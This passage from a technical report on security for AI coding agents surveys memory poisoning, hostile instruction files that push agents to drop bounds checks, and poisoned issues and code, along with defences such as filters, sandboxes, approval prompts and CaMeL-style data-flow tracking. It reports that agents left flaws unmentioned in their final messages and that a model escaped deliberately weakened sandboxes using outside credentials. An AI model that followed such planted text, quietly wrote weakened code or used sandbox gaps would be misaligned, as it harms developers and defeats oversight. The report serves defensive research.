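Leong's strongest defence removes the tool that reads stored memories, so the agent can see the names of its notes but not their contents. This cut the attack success rate to zero for eight of the nine models, but it also makes the memory nearly useless. On another hosting service, three models still leaked data in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs, because they found the attacker's original document again and reconstructed the rule from it. A team that cleans an agent's memory therefore also has to remove the source document from anything the agent can search.

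### Checking entries before they are saved

Some defences judge each entry before storing it. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave every candidate entry a trust score based on the safety of its code, its relevance and whether its answer was correct. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including the genuine ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, although 54 of the 82 were malicious. Part of the score came from comparing answers with the dataset's known solutions, which a deployed agent would not have.

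Instructing models to be more careful about what they save works well for some of them. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a set of such instructions and reduced storage of false preferences and beliefs to zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.6, the rate fell to 6%, then rose to 65% when the attacker adapted the payload to the new instructions. The models still saved what users directly asked them to save, but that check doesn't cover the more likely problem for a coding agent, which is failing to learn a build command from a README because it is outside content.

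Torres and colleagues combine a policy on what the agent may save, which has three levels of strictness, with an optional second check that screens entries as the agent retrieves them. They report that this greatly reduces successful attacks while making the agent only slightly less useful. The second check matters because it also covers entries saved before the policy was in place.

A system could also ask the user to confirm each new memory. This suits a coding agent better than an email assistant that works unattended, since a developer is often present when a session ends and knows where the project's releases go. The prompt should show the source beside the entry, because a developer is more likely to question "releases go to this server, according to a web page read today" than the same claim without its source. But a developer who sees twenty prompts a day will probably start approving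 them unread. Asking only about entries that name a server, a package or a command would reduce the number of prompts, but it would let other false entries through.

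## Steering an agent to write insecure code

An outsider can steer a coding agent into leaving a flaw in the code it writes, which an attacker can exploit once the developer releases the code. The agent can do this while completing its task and without running any suspicious commands. Permission prompts and sandboxes offer little protection, because the user asked the agent to edit the code.

A missing check is an easy flaw to overlook. This C function returns one number from a list:

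```c
int get_item(const int *items, int count, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= count) return -1;
    return items[i];
}
```

The line that begins with `if` is a bounds check, which rejects positions outside the list. If an agent leaves it out, the project's tests still pass, because they only read items 0, 1 and 2 of a three-item list. But C doesn't stop a program from reading past the end of a list. If `i` comes from a file that a stranger sent, trying to read item 5,000 may crash the program or return whatever is stored at that point in memory. Functional tests usually cover the input a program is meant to handle, so a security test has to supply unexpected input, such as a position outside the list.

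*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) reports that the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble a network message from its fragments. All three passed the full public test suite, but 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded because none of the programs checked whether fragments overlapped. The protocol notes had listed the rule about overlaps.

Agents often write vulnerable code even without an attacker. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* tests them on 186 feature requests for which human programmers had written a vulnerable version. SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the requests and secure code for 11.8%. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), OpenCode with GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93% of the same requests and the security tests on 28%. To measure an attack's effect, researchers therefore have to compare the code an agent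 writes under attack with the code it writes otherwise.

### The Bochum experiment

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, Ruhr University Bochum, October 2026) makes this comparison for hostile instruction files. The researchers planted a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that presented removing defensive checks as good engineering. Their attacker can change this file and knows what type of flaw the task could produce, but cannot change the developer's request or the rest of the repository.

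The researchers chose 12 classes of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and wrote two files for each class. Each file contains the argument that internal code should trust the values it receives because the component that first admits the data is responsible for checking them. Real projects sometimes divide the work this way, but it is dangerous if no other component checks the data.

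The milder file, about 400 words long, presents this as qualified guidance. The forceful one, 600 to 700 words long, calls each redundant check "a betrayal of the architecture" and tells the agent to disregard code comments that recommend one. It also says the only standard of correctness is that the code compiles and passes the unit tests. Neither file contains the word "security" or names the function the agent will write.

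The tasks came from *SecRepoBench* (2025), a benchmark of 318 tasks in 27 C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent fills in missing code where programmers once fixed a known flaw. The Bochum team used 36 tasks, three per class, from projects whose tasks ran quickly. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted each task once without an instruction file, once with the mild file and once with the forceful one.

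The researchers counted code as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the flawed version no longer triggered a memory error. They counted it as functional if it passed every developer test that the reference fix passes.

Neither file had a consistent effect. Compared with the runs without a file, the share of secure completions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, or at most three tasks, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. Between 80% and 92% of completions were functional in every condition.

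Six of Qwen's tasks lacked a result in at least one condition, which left 204 pairs, each with one completion from a run with a file and one from a run without. In 30 pairs, only one completion was secure. It came from the run without a file in 15 pairs and from the run with a file in the other 15.

### What one run per task can establish

An agent can write different code each time it attempts the same task. If it writes secure code in 90% of attempts, whatever the instruction file contains, then in 18% of pairs of attempts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) one will be secure and the other won't. The Bochum pairs differed in this way 15% of the time, so chance alone could account for all 30 differences.

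Santos de Moura and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the files affected the code, though only slightly and inconsistently. Their data don't establish any effect, because they didn't run the agents twice without a file to measure how often two completions differ anyway.

The experiment could also have missed a real effect. For one agent and one file, the researchers treat a change in fewer than six tasks as indistinguishable from chance. If a file had no effect and five tasks changed, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. A file that caused a flaw in one extra task out of ten would therefore usually go undetected. Three tasks per class are also too few to show whether the files worked for one type of flaw but not another.

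The even split across all 204 pairs implies an average effect of zero, with a 95% interval of about 5 points in either direction if the pairs were independent. The true interval is wider, because each run without a file appears in two pairs and all three agents attempted the same tasks. Even so, an average fall of 30 points would have been hard to miss. This is good evidence that these files did not cause widespread damage, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

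The security test is also limited because it uses only one crashing input per task, and code that handles this input may fail on a similar one. *PatchBench* (2026) found this problem in agents' security fixes. Of 81 patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original crash but failed wider tests, 41 had only an incomplete local check. The Bochum test could miss the change if an instruction file led an agent to weaken a check without removing it, or to drop an unrelated one.

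The researchers plan to run each task at least three times and to add a harmless instruction file as a control, which would separate the effect of the hostile guidance from the effect of having any instruction file.

### Larger effects through other channels

*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can make models write vulnerable code without planting any instructions, by changing names in shared code without changing what the code does. In one demonstration, the researchers removed a word from the name of a setting in a web project. GitHub Copilot, which automatically reads nearby code, had written a safe database search with the old name, but with the new one it wrote a search that was open to SQL injection. GitHub has since fixed this case.

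Across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack turned an average of 52% of correct Python solutions on the CWEval benchmark into ones that still worked but were vulnerable. In the three cases that Štorek and colleagues examined closely, the vulnerable code lacked a check present in the safe version, the same kind of omission that the Bochum files encouraged.

However, the researchers got the 52% by searching for a successful name change separately for each task, using about 3,000 to 6,000 queries on average, so it doesn't describe the effect of a typical change. For most models, trying changes at random worked almost as well as the guided search, so the number of attempts probably explains much of the success. The benchmark also has only 25 Python tasks, and the models solved 36% to 52% of them before the attack, so each model's rate is based on about 9 to 13 tasks.

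Stored preferences can also lead an assistant to write insecure code. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer tells a chat assistant to remember a shortcut that is convenient for debugging, such as an outdated encryption method. The assistant later applies the shortcut to code that needs to be secure. There is no attacker in this scenario, but one could exploit the same weakness by planting the preference, as Pulipaka's team did with other false statements in ChatGPT.

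Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 194 tasks in five programming languages, with three attempts per task. For each task, they stored a preference for the insecure pattern used in the benchmark's faulty solution. Vulnerability rates rose by 2.7 to 50.3 points. On the 100 Python tasks, the rise was 13.8 points for ChatGPT, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen. The largest rises came from the other languages, which had only 19 to 31 tasks each.

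The preferences were also hard to replace. When given a different preference, ChatGPT and Gemini both stored it alongside the old one. When the new preference explicitly contradicted the old one, ChatGPT replaced the old entry. Gemini kept both, but its vulnerability rate fell to about what it was without any memory.

An attacker can also put the harmful suggestion in the task. Peng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, added advice to the end of GitHub issues that they asked agents to fix. One version recommended logging variable values to help with debugging. An agent that followed it could fix the bug and pass every test while writing sensitive data to a log. This attack succeeded 40.7% of the time against GPT-5 Mini in the OpenHands agent. Without added advice, four models left a vulnerability in 4.3% to 6.0% of their working patches.

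The project page for *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* reports that the logging advice raised the rate of leaking patches from 0.8% to 54.2% for Kimi-K2, but only from 9.5% to 19.0% for Qwen3-Coder. Advice that would introduce other flaws, such as SQL injection, was generally less successful. The page's summary figures are less reliable because it gives an overall success rate of at least 18.1% for every combination of agent and model, but averages of only 9.7% to 14.7% for each agent.

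The attack still worked when the researchers made the agent follow a recording of clean intermediate steps. With Kimi-K2, it succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% without the recording. The researchers attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state. A simpler description is that the issue's text was still in the context when the model wrote the patch. Someone monitoring only the agent's commands would have seen nothing wrong.

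Attackers can improve on fixed advice by tailoring the issue. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, generated hostile issue descriptions with a system called SWExploit. In the most successful case, 91% of the working patches were vulnerable, compared with less than 20% for the other attacks they tested. (This team is separate from the one that studied stored preferences.)

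### Whether the results conflict

XOXO and the issue attacks used older models than the Bochum experiment, but model age can't explain the whole difference in results. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found large effects with current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects and ran each task five times. Each project had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere followed a secure pattern and one in which it followed an insecure pattern, such as omitting a bounds check.

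The agents wrote secure code 25 to 49 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex fell the most, from 91% to 42%. Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks, but an attacker who got one vulnerable function accepted could exploit the same tendency. Their experiment is the closest comparison to Bochum's because it also used C and C++ projects and tested security with an input known to cause a crash.

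| Study | What influenced the agent | How closely it matched the task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | An instruction file discouraging checks | It addressed the class of flaw | No instruction file, one run each | Secure code changed by −8 to +6 points |
| Štorek and colleagues | Changed names in nearby code | The researchers searched for a change that worked on each task | The model's correct solutions before the attack | 52% became vulnerable, on average |
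| Chen and colleagues | A stored coding preference | It named an insecure pattern for that task | No memory, three runs each | Vulnerability rates rose by 2.7 to 50.3 points |
| Peng and colleagues | Advice added to an issue | It recommended the code to add | The original issue | Leaking patches rose from 0.8% to 54.2% for Kimi-K2 |
| Sun and colleagues | Insecure code elsewhere in the project | It performed a similar operation | Secure code in the same places, five runs each | Secure code fell by 25 to 49 points |

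These results are compatible because, in the four studies with large effects, the planted or existing material was specific to the code the agent had to write. The Bochum files contained a general argument, and the agent had to work out which check to omit. *Bad Memory* fits this pattern, since Opus 4.7 usually followed a planted rule that named a particular library version.

A second experiment by Sun and colleagues also supports this explanation. They asked agents to write a web application in a folder that already contained unrelated applications. When those applications had the kinds of flaw that the new one could have, the share of correct and secure code was on average only 3.4 points lower than when the folder contained no other applications. This drop is within the range of the Bochum results.

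The gap of 25 to 49 points between secure and insecure examples includes any benefit from the secure ones as well as the harm from the insecure ones. In the Bochum study, the project's own code stayed the same and may often have contained the checks that the file discouraged. The milder file asked for code "consistent with adjacent code", which would have worked against the attack wherever that code had such checks. When Sun's team told agents to follow the project's style, the gap widened to between 39 and 55 points.

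In *PRECEPT* (2026), a library of written security principles reduced how often agents reintroduced a type of flaw they had previously fixed, from 26.7% to 11.5%. The Bochum result therefore doesn't mean that agents ignore written security guidance. Researchers could test whether specific guidance is more dangerous than general guidance by running the same tasks repeatedly with each of three planted texts: a general argument, an instruction to omit a named check, and an example without that check.

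### What agents tell the developer

A developer reviewing a patch may rely on the agent's final message to explain it. In the Bochum experiment, Claude Code named the instruction file in about two thirds of these messages. In one, it wrote, "As the project's CLAUDE.md asks, I added no extra null or bounds checks", and warned that malformed input could still cause an invalid memory access. The code was vulnerable, but a developer who read the message would have known about the file and the danger.

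OpenCode's two models mentioned the file almost only in their reasoning, which the developer may never read. DeepSeek called the forceful file an attack in a third of its sessions, but never the milder one. In 18 sessions, the two models described the file as an attack in their reasoning, but they mentioned it in the final message in only four of those. Claude Code never called the file an attack, but it records only a summary of its reasoning, so it may have been more suspicious than the records show.

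Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. Of the 18 sessions, three produced insecure code where the run without a file had been secure, and two produced secure code where that run had been insecure. In one of the three, DeepSeek called the file "an adversarial instruction trying to make me write unsafe code" and decided to disregard it, but still wrote vulnerable code. The file may have influenced DeepSeek anyway, or DeepSeek may have made an ordinary mistake. One run per condition is too few to tell which.

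The way a harness delivers the file may affect whether the agent mentions it. Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same insecure preferences on Python tasks in three ways:

| Where the preference appeared | ChatGPT mentioned it | Gemini mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| System prompt | 15.3% | 28.7% |
| User's prompt | 56.3% | 57.3% |

Claude Code delivers its instruction file as a user message, while OpenCode delivers it as system context, so the same pattern could partly explain the Bochum results. Running one model in both harnesses would help separate the effect of the delivery method from differences between the models.

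With insecure memories, the share of vulnerable programs that came with a warning rose slightly, from 22.0% to 27.6% for ChatGPT and from 13.9% to 15.2% for Gemini. Chen and colleagues nevertheless claim that insecure memories also make assistants less likely to warn about risks. They subtract the increase in the warning rate from the larger increase in vulnerable code, but the warning rate is a share of vulnerable programs, so it already accounts for there being more of them. Users did receive more vulnerable code without a warning, but only because the assistants wrote more vulnerable code.

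An agent can name an instruction file without warning about a flaw. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, Opus 5.5 raised the possibility of the relevant flaw in its final message in 11.8% of vulnerable completions. Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. Codex also rarely gave warnings in CIPR, raising an alert in about a tenth of runs without skills.

Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents identified the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. When asked instead to explain their choices, the agents said in 75% to 79% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A developer who asks the agent to check its patch for bugs is therefore much more likely to learn of a flaw than one who reads only the final message.

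## Defences and how well they hold

An agent can find flaws by checking a patch it has already written, but most defences try to act earlier. Some try to make the model, or a filter in front of it, reject planted text. Others accept that an attacker may deceive the agent and limit what the agent can do afterwards. Researchers and developers have measured how well rejection works many times, but they have not shown that it always works. They have rarely measured how well limits on the agent's actions work, though a defender can often tell from a limit's design what it will stop.

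### Training models to resist injection

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions to teach them to treat tool results as information. This adds little to the cost of a session, but users can't do it themselves and have to wait for the developer's next release.

For its July 2026 system card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic then repeated the test with probes, which are filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. These results are for models with extended thinking switched on.

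| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Opus 5 resisted the attacks far better than Opus 4.8, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement if Opus 4.8 was among the models Anthropic used to optimise the attacker. Anthropic had optimised it on an earlier set of models and then reused it on newer ones. Tailoring attacks to a model can make them much more effective. TrojanForge succeeded against Opus 4.8 more than twice as often when it could adapt its attacks to that model and retry them.

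Results in one setting are also a poor guide to results in another. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in the coding test, yet 29.7% of attempts succeeded against it in a browser test without safeguards. Even a perfect score may not be repeated in later tests. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in February 2026. Opus 4.8, a later model, did worse in a later test, more probably because the test was harder than because the model was weaker.

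Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. However, it refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models tested. Resistance to injected instructions and refusal of harmful user requests therefore need separate measurements.

Anthropic compared its models with those of other developers using 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference would not have favoured Anthropic. Still, the figures come from a competitor of Meta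 and OpenAI. The benchmark is also not fully independent of the companies it ranks, because the competition's organisers, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), include staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as well as two government institutes.

All these tests use instructions hidden in tool results, which is how Anthropic defines prompt injection. They don't cover a poisoned test file that contains no instructions, and in the CIPR benchmark Codex was no safer with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. They also don't cover a planted line in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code presents as the user's own message.

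### A low rate over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

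But the formula often overestimates the results of real tests. This table compares its predictions with published figures, including those for the older Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table's first column of percentages gives the average success rate per attempt.

| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Measured |
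|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, operating a graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

In the last row, the average success rate of 0.54% doesn't match the rate in any of the 14 scenarios. Roughly 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. In each of the other 13, all 200 attempts failed.

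Variation between scenarios always makes the result lower than predicted. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, which predicts that 100 attempts will produce at least one success in 63% of scenarios, but the actual figure is about 43%. A defender should therefore count the scenarios in which any attack succeeded, as well as the attempts that succeeded. For Opus 5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, which is a better guide to the danger from a persistent attacker than its 0.56% success rate per attempt.

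Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than they would if they were independent. TrojanForge learned from each failure, so its later versions had a better chance than its first. Anthropic argues that real attackers don't know the target's exact setup and that they risk detection when they keep trying. That is a fair point about attacks on one company's live system, but the victim can't detect an attacker rehearsing against a private copy of Claude Code.

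### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who adapted to the defence they faced defeated 12 published defences. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported success rates near zero. One of the 12 was spotlighting, which marks text from outsiders and which Microsoft uses in its Azure DevOps server. Its failure rate rose from as low as 1% against fixed attacks to more than 95% against adaptive ones.

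The researchers gave their attackers large budgets to test whether each defence could fail. The resulting success rates don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, but they show that a low rate against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic cites the paper to explain why it has moved away from fixed lists. Its own coding test is only partly adaptive, because the attacker had adapted to other models and not to Opus 5.

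### Filters

A filter inspects text before the model acts on it, on the assumption that hostile text looks different from ordinary text. With Anthropic's probes, which are one example, the number of coding scenarios in which Shade succeeded fell from 13 to 4 for Opus 5 and from 23 to 15 for Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5 it rose from 8 to 11. That rise is probably due to chance, but there is no evidence from this test that the probes protected that model.

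Wu and colleagues tested other filters on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. Agents carried out 67.4% of the requested harmful actions without a defence and 67.6% with Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta. Llama Guard 3, a much larger classifier, reduced the rate to 42.7%. When the researchers wrapped the same requests in a role-playing template, Prompt Guard 2 blocked 99.6% of them. It evidently recognised the template rather than the harm, so an attacker can evade such a filter by avoiding familiar templates.

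*SkillJect* (2026) tested four scanners that look for poisoned skills before a user installs them. Their accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 65.0%, so even the best scanner was wrong about a third of the time.

A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, neither Prompt Guard nor Llama Guard led an agent to refuse any of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds, but the tests used only the task descriptions. A filter on tool results has to screen installation notes, error messages and security documentation, where commands and warnings are normal, so it may raise more false alarms.

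### Written guidance

A team that can't retrain a model can still give it security rules. With SkillShield, Wu and colleagues generate a document of these rules and put it in the system prompt before the session starts. They generated one set of documents from known attacks and another from recorded cases in which an unprotected agent had failed to refuse. Each document was limited to about 2,400 tokens, and some covered all types of attack while others covered only one.

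| Defence | Harmful actions carried out, rules from known attacks | Harmful actions carried out, rules from recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| One document for all types of attack | 43.6% | 40.1% |
| One document for a related group of types | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| One document for the exact type | 14.5% | 10.1% |

Without any rules, the rate was 67.4%. The general document did about as well as Llama Guard 3, without a second model. It also reduced the average severity of the malware the agents wrote from 3.37 to 0.58 on a scale of 10. The strong results in the last row depend on the defender knowing the type of attack before the session, which is seldom possible for a general coding agent.

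Even the average for the general document should be read with care, because with the rules from recorded failures, gpt-oss-120b carried out 7.4% of the harmful actions, while the other five models averaged 46.7%. It refused only 0.1% of the requests. It usually attempted the harmful action and failed, and a team shouldn't rely on such failures. The general document also did worse than Llama Guard when an attacker added a role-playing frame, with a rate of 47.8% against 43.2%.

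In one experiment, guidance worked better when it kept concrete details about dangerous commands and file locations. For a group of related attacks, the researchers copied the rules for each exact type into one document instead of having a model merge them, keeping the same length limit. The rate fell from 36.2% to 26.5%. The merged version had lost those details. This agrees with the success of the specific AGENTS.md rule that Day and colleagues tested.

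In SkillShield's tests, the hostile request always came through the user's own channel, so the results don't measure protection against planted text. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested a warning that told agents to disregard malicious content in skills, and nearly all the agents still followed more than 70% of the attacks hidden there. The test used only the 30% of attacks that had worked best without a defence, so the figure isn't an average over all attacks, but it does show that a general warning does little against strong ones.

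The rules caused few unnecessary refusals. With rules from known attacks, agents refused at most 0.14% of the 731 ordinary tasks on average, although one document based on recorded failures made one model refuse 16.3%. Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether agents still completed the tasks. They estimate that the document takes up 2.4% to 12% of a ten-step session. This estimate counts the document's text only once, even though a harness sends the system prompt with every model call.

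### Human and automatic approval

Approval by a person works if the prompt shows what a command will do and the person reads it. The prompt didn't show this in 0DIN's demonstration, where the command only appeared to initialise a project, or in Invariant Labs' experiment, where Cursor's dialog hid the field containing a private key. Users have even more to check at a trust prompt, because one answer covers everything in a folder.

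The second condition fails as prompts multiply. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that constant requests lead people to pay less attention to what they authorise. Suppose a developer sees 50 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. A hostile prompt would arrive about once in 200 working days. A developer who approved everything unread would be right 99.99% of the time, so daily work would not teach them to read more carefully.

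How much protection approval gives in practice is unknown. Neither CIPR nor Manifold's Azure DevOps attack shows how often a developer would have refused the harmful step, because the agents in both acted without approval. Approval probably helps most when requests for it are rare and the requested action is plainly out of place, as it was in Manifold's attack.

Automatic approval replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that judges each action. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic's auto mode combines such a classifier with probes on incoming text, so an attack has to get past both.

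In Anthropic's browser test, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments, auto mode reduced successful attempts from 3.70% to zero for Opus 5 and from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is based on this result. Zero successes in 129 environments is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% of environments, and the browser test doesn't show how auto mode performs on coding tasks. A classifier that blocked every action would also score zero, so interpreting the result requires knowing how many harmless actions auto mode blocked, which the card's results for this test don't include.

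In July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that planted text could lead the automatic approval modes of Claude Code and Codex to allow harmful commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

### Sandboxes and restricted networks

A sandbox can limit the damage from an attack without detecting it. According to Exame, Claude Code's sandbox restricts which files and folders a command can reach and which network connections it can make, and software outside the model enforces both limits. A file limit that excluded the user's home folder would keep SSH keys from hostile code started by a test runner, even if the model didn't detect that code.

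This protection covers only programs inside the sandbox, so it would not have contained TrustFall's MCP servers. Security teams can check such boundaries more easily if they can read the code, which is one reason for Anthropic to open-source its sandbox.

The network limit is harder to set than the file limit. Blocking everything is safe, but then the agent can't install packages or read documentation. Allowing a few sites leaves a way out, because permission to contact a site covers everything a program can do there, as Meged's attack through Hugging Face showed. An agent that may reach npm to install packages could also publish one if it found a publishing token. A team can close that gap with a read-only copy of the registry, but must then maintain the copy.

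A sandbox also doesn't prevent the finished work from causing harm once it leaves the sandbox. A hijacked agent can write a hostile test or a new hook inside the sandbox, and the developer may later run it outside. Making settings and instruction files read-only prevents the hook but not the hostile test, because writing tests is part of the agent's job.

Anthropic tested how its models behave when a sandbox has gaps, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. No outsider was steering the models, so these figures don't measure resistance to attack. But they show that a model can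 find and use a gap without an attacker's help, and planted text could prompt it to look for one. According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation warns that a model's behaviour is not a security control.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires, which limits what an attacker gains if an attack succeeds. For example, an agent that holds no publishing token can't leak one, however the attacker words the request.

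Giving an agent only the permissions its task needs requires someone to know those needs in advance, which is difficult for a request such as "find out why the build fails". Narrow accounts also take work to create and maintain, and an agent that lacks a permission it needs may stop halfway through. Credentials that expire within minutes reduce the harm from theft after a session, but not from hostile code that runs during it.

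Indirect access is easy to miss. Cline's maintainers had limited their triage agent's GitHub token but overlooked the agent's access to the build cache. To apply the principle fully, a team has to ask what every later job will do with the files the agent leaves behind. That question leads to the redesigned triage workflow, in which the second job accepts only one label from a fixed list.

### Tracking where data came from

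Some designs prevent planted text from determining any of the agent's actions. One of the best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program that connects them.

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to label issue 412, which a stranger wrote. The agent has access to a secret deployment key.

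1. The first model sees the maintainer's request but never the issue. It writes a short plan in code:

```python
issue = get_issue(412)
label = ask_reader("Is this a bug, a feature or a question?", issue)
add_label(412, label)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan one line at a time. It records that the text in `issue` came from a stranger.
3. The second model, `ask_reader`, reads the issue and answers the question. It has no tools. The interpreter marks its answer as untrusted too, because it depends on the issue.
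4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. A policy might allow an untrusted value as a label only if the value is "bug", "feature" or "question".

If the issue contains an instruction to publish the deployment key, the second model may try to follow it, but it can only return text. The plan has no line that reads the key, and the issue can't add one, so the worst result is a wrong label.

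Information-flow control is the older and more general idea behind the marks. Each value carries one label for whether the system trusts its source and another for whether the value is secret. When a step combines several values, the result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and secret if any input was secret. Fixed rules then prevent the harness from running any command that depends on an untrusted value and from publishing any value that depends on a secret.

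An agent that works in one continuous context, without CaMeL's separate plan, could follow the same rules:

| What the context contains | Trusted | Secret | What the harness refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's request | Yes | No | Nothing |
| The request and the public issue | No | No | Running commands |
| The request, the issue and the deployment key | No | Yes | Running commands and posting publicly |

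In the last row, the harness blocks a public comment even if the model is completely deceived. It also blocks a harmless reply such as "thanks, we'll look into it", because the key was in the model's context when it wrote the reply and the harness can't determine whether the reply depends on the key. CaMeL can allow the reply because its interpreter tracks each value separately, which shows that the key was never an input.

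Microsoft has built a system of this kind, FIDES, which, according to PYMNTS, prevents indirect prompt injection deterministically. That guarantee covers only what its policies forbid. Untrusted text can still make an allowed answer false, and someone has to write those policies correctly.

CaMeL's guarantees make some tasks impossible or dependent on a person's approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The loss is modest, but none of these tasks involved working on a code repository.

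### Why coding strains this design

CaMeL works best when the first model can plan the task without seeing untrusted data. The steps for labelling an issue are known in advance, but to fix a failing test, an agent has to read the error before it knows which file to open, and read the file before it knows what to change. Each step depends on text that an outsider may have written, so the planner can't plan the fix without reading that text and losing its protection.

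The labels also spread quickly. In a project with outside contributors, nearly every file is untrusted. Once the agent opens one, its context becomes untrusted, and so does any code it writes. A strict rule would then stop it from running the tests the user asked it to run. An office assistant can treat an email purely as information, but a coding agent often has to run the code it works on.

A team can relax the rule by trusting every file a maintainer has approved. This makes the agent useful again but also brings back the danger, since Miasma spread through commits made under maintainers' names.

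A more promising compromise is to run untrusted code only where it can do little harm. The agent could read, edit and test in a sandbox with no secrets and no open network connection, so hostile code could ruin the sandbox but not steal a token. The sandbox would release only a patch, which the system would label as untrusted. A separate job with publishing credentials would accept the patch only after someone had reviewed it.

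The patch remains the weak point because someone could have steered the agent into writing a flaw. No label shows whether a missing bounds check was deliberate, so the reviewer has to find the flaw in the code itself.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Full information-flow control takes considerable engineering. Two simpler rules ask only which abilities an agent has at the same time.

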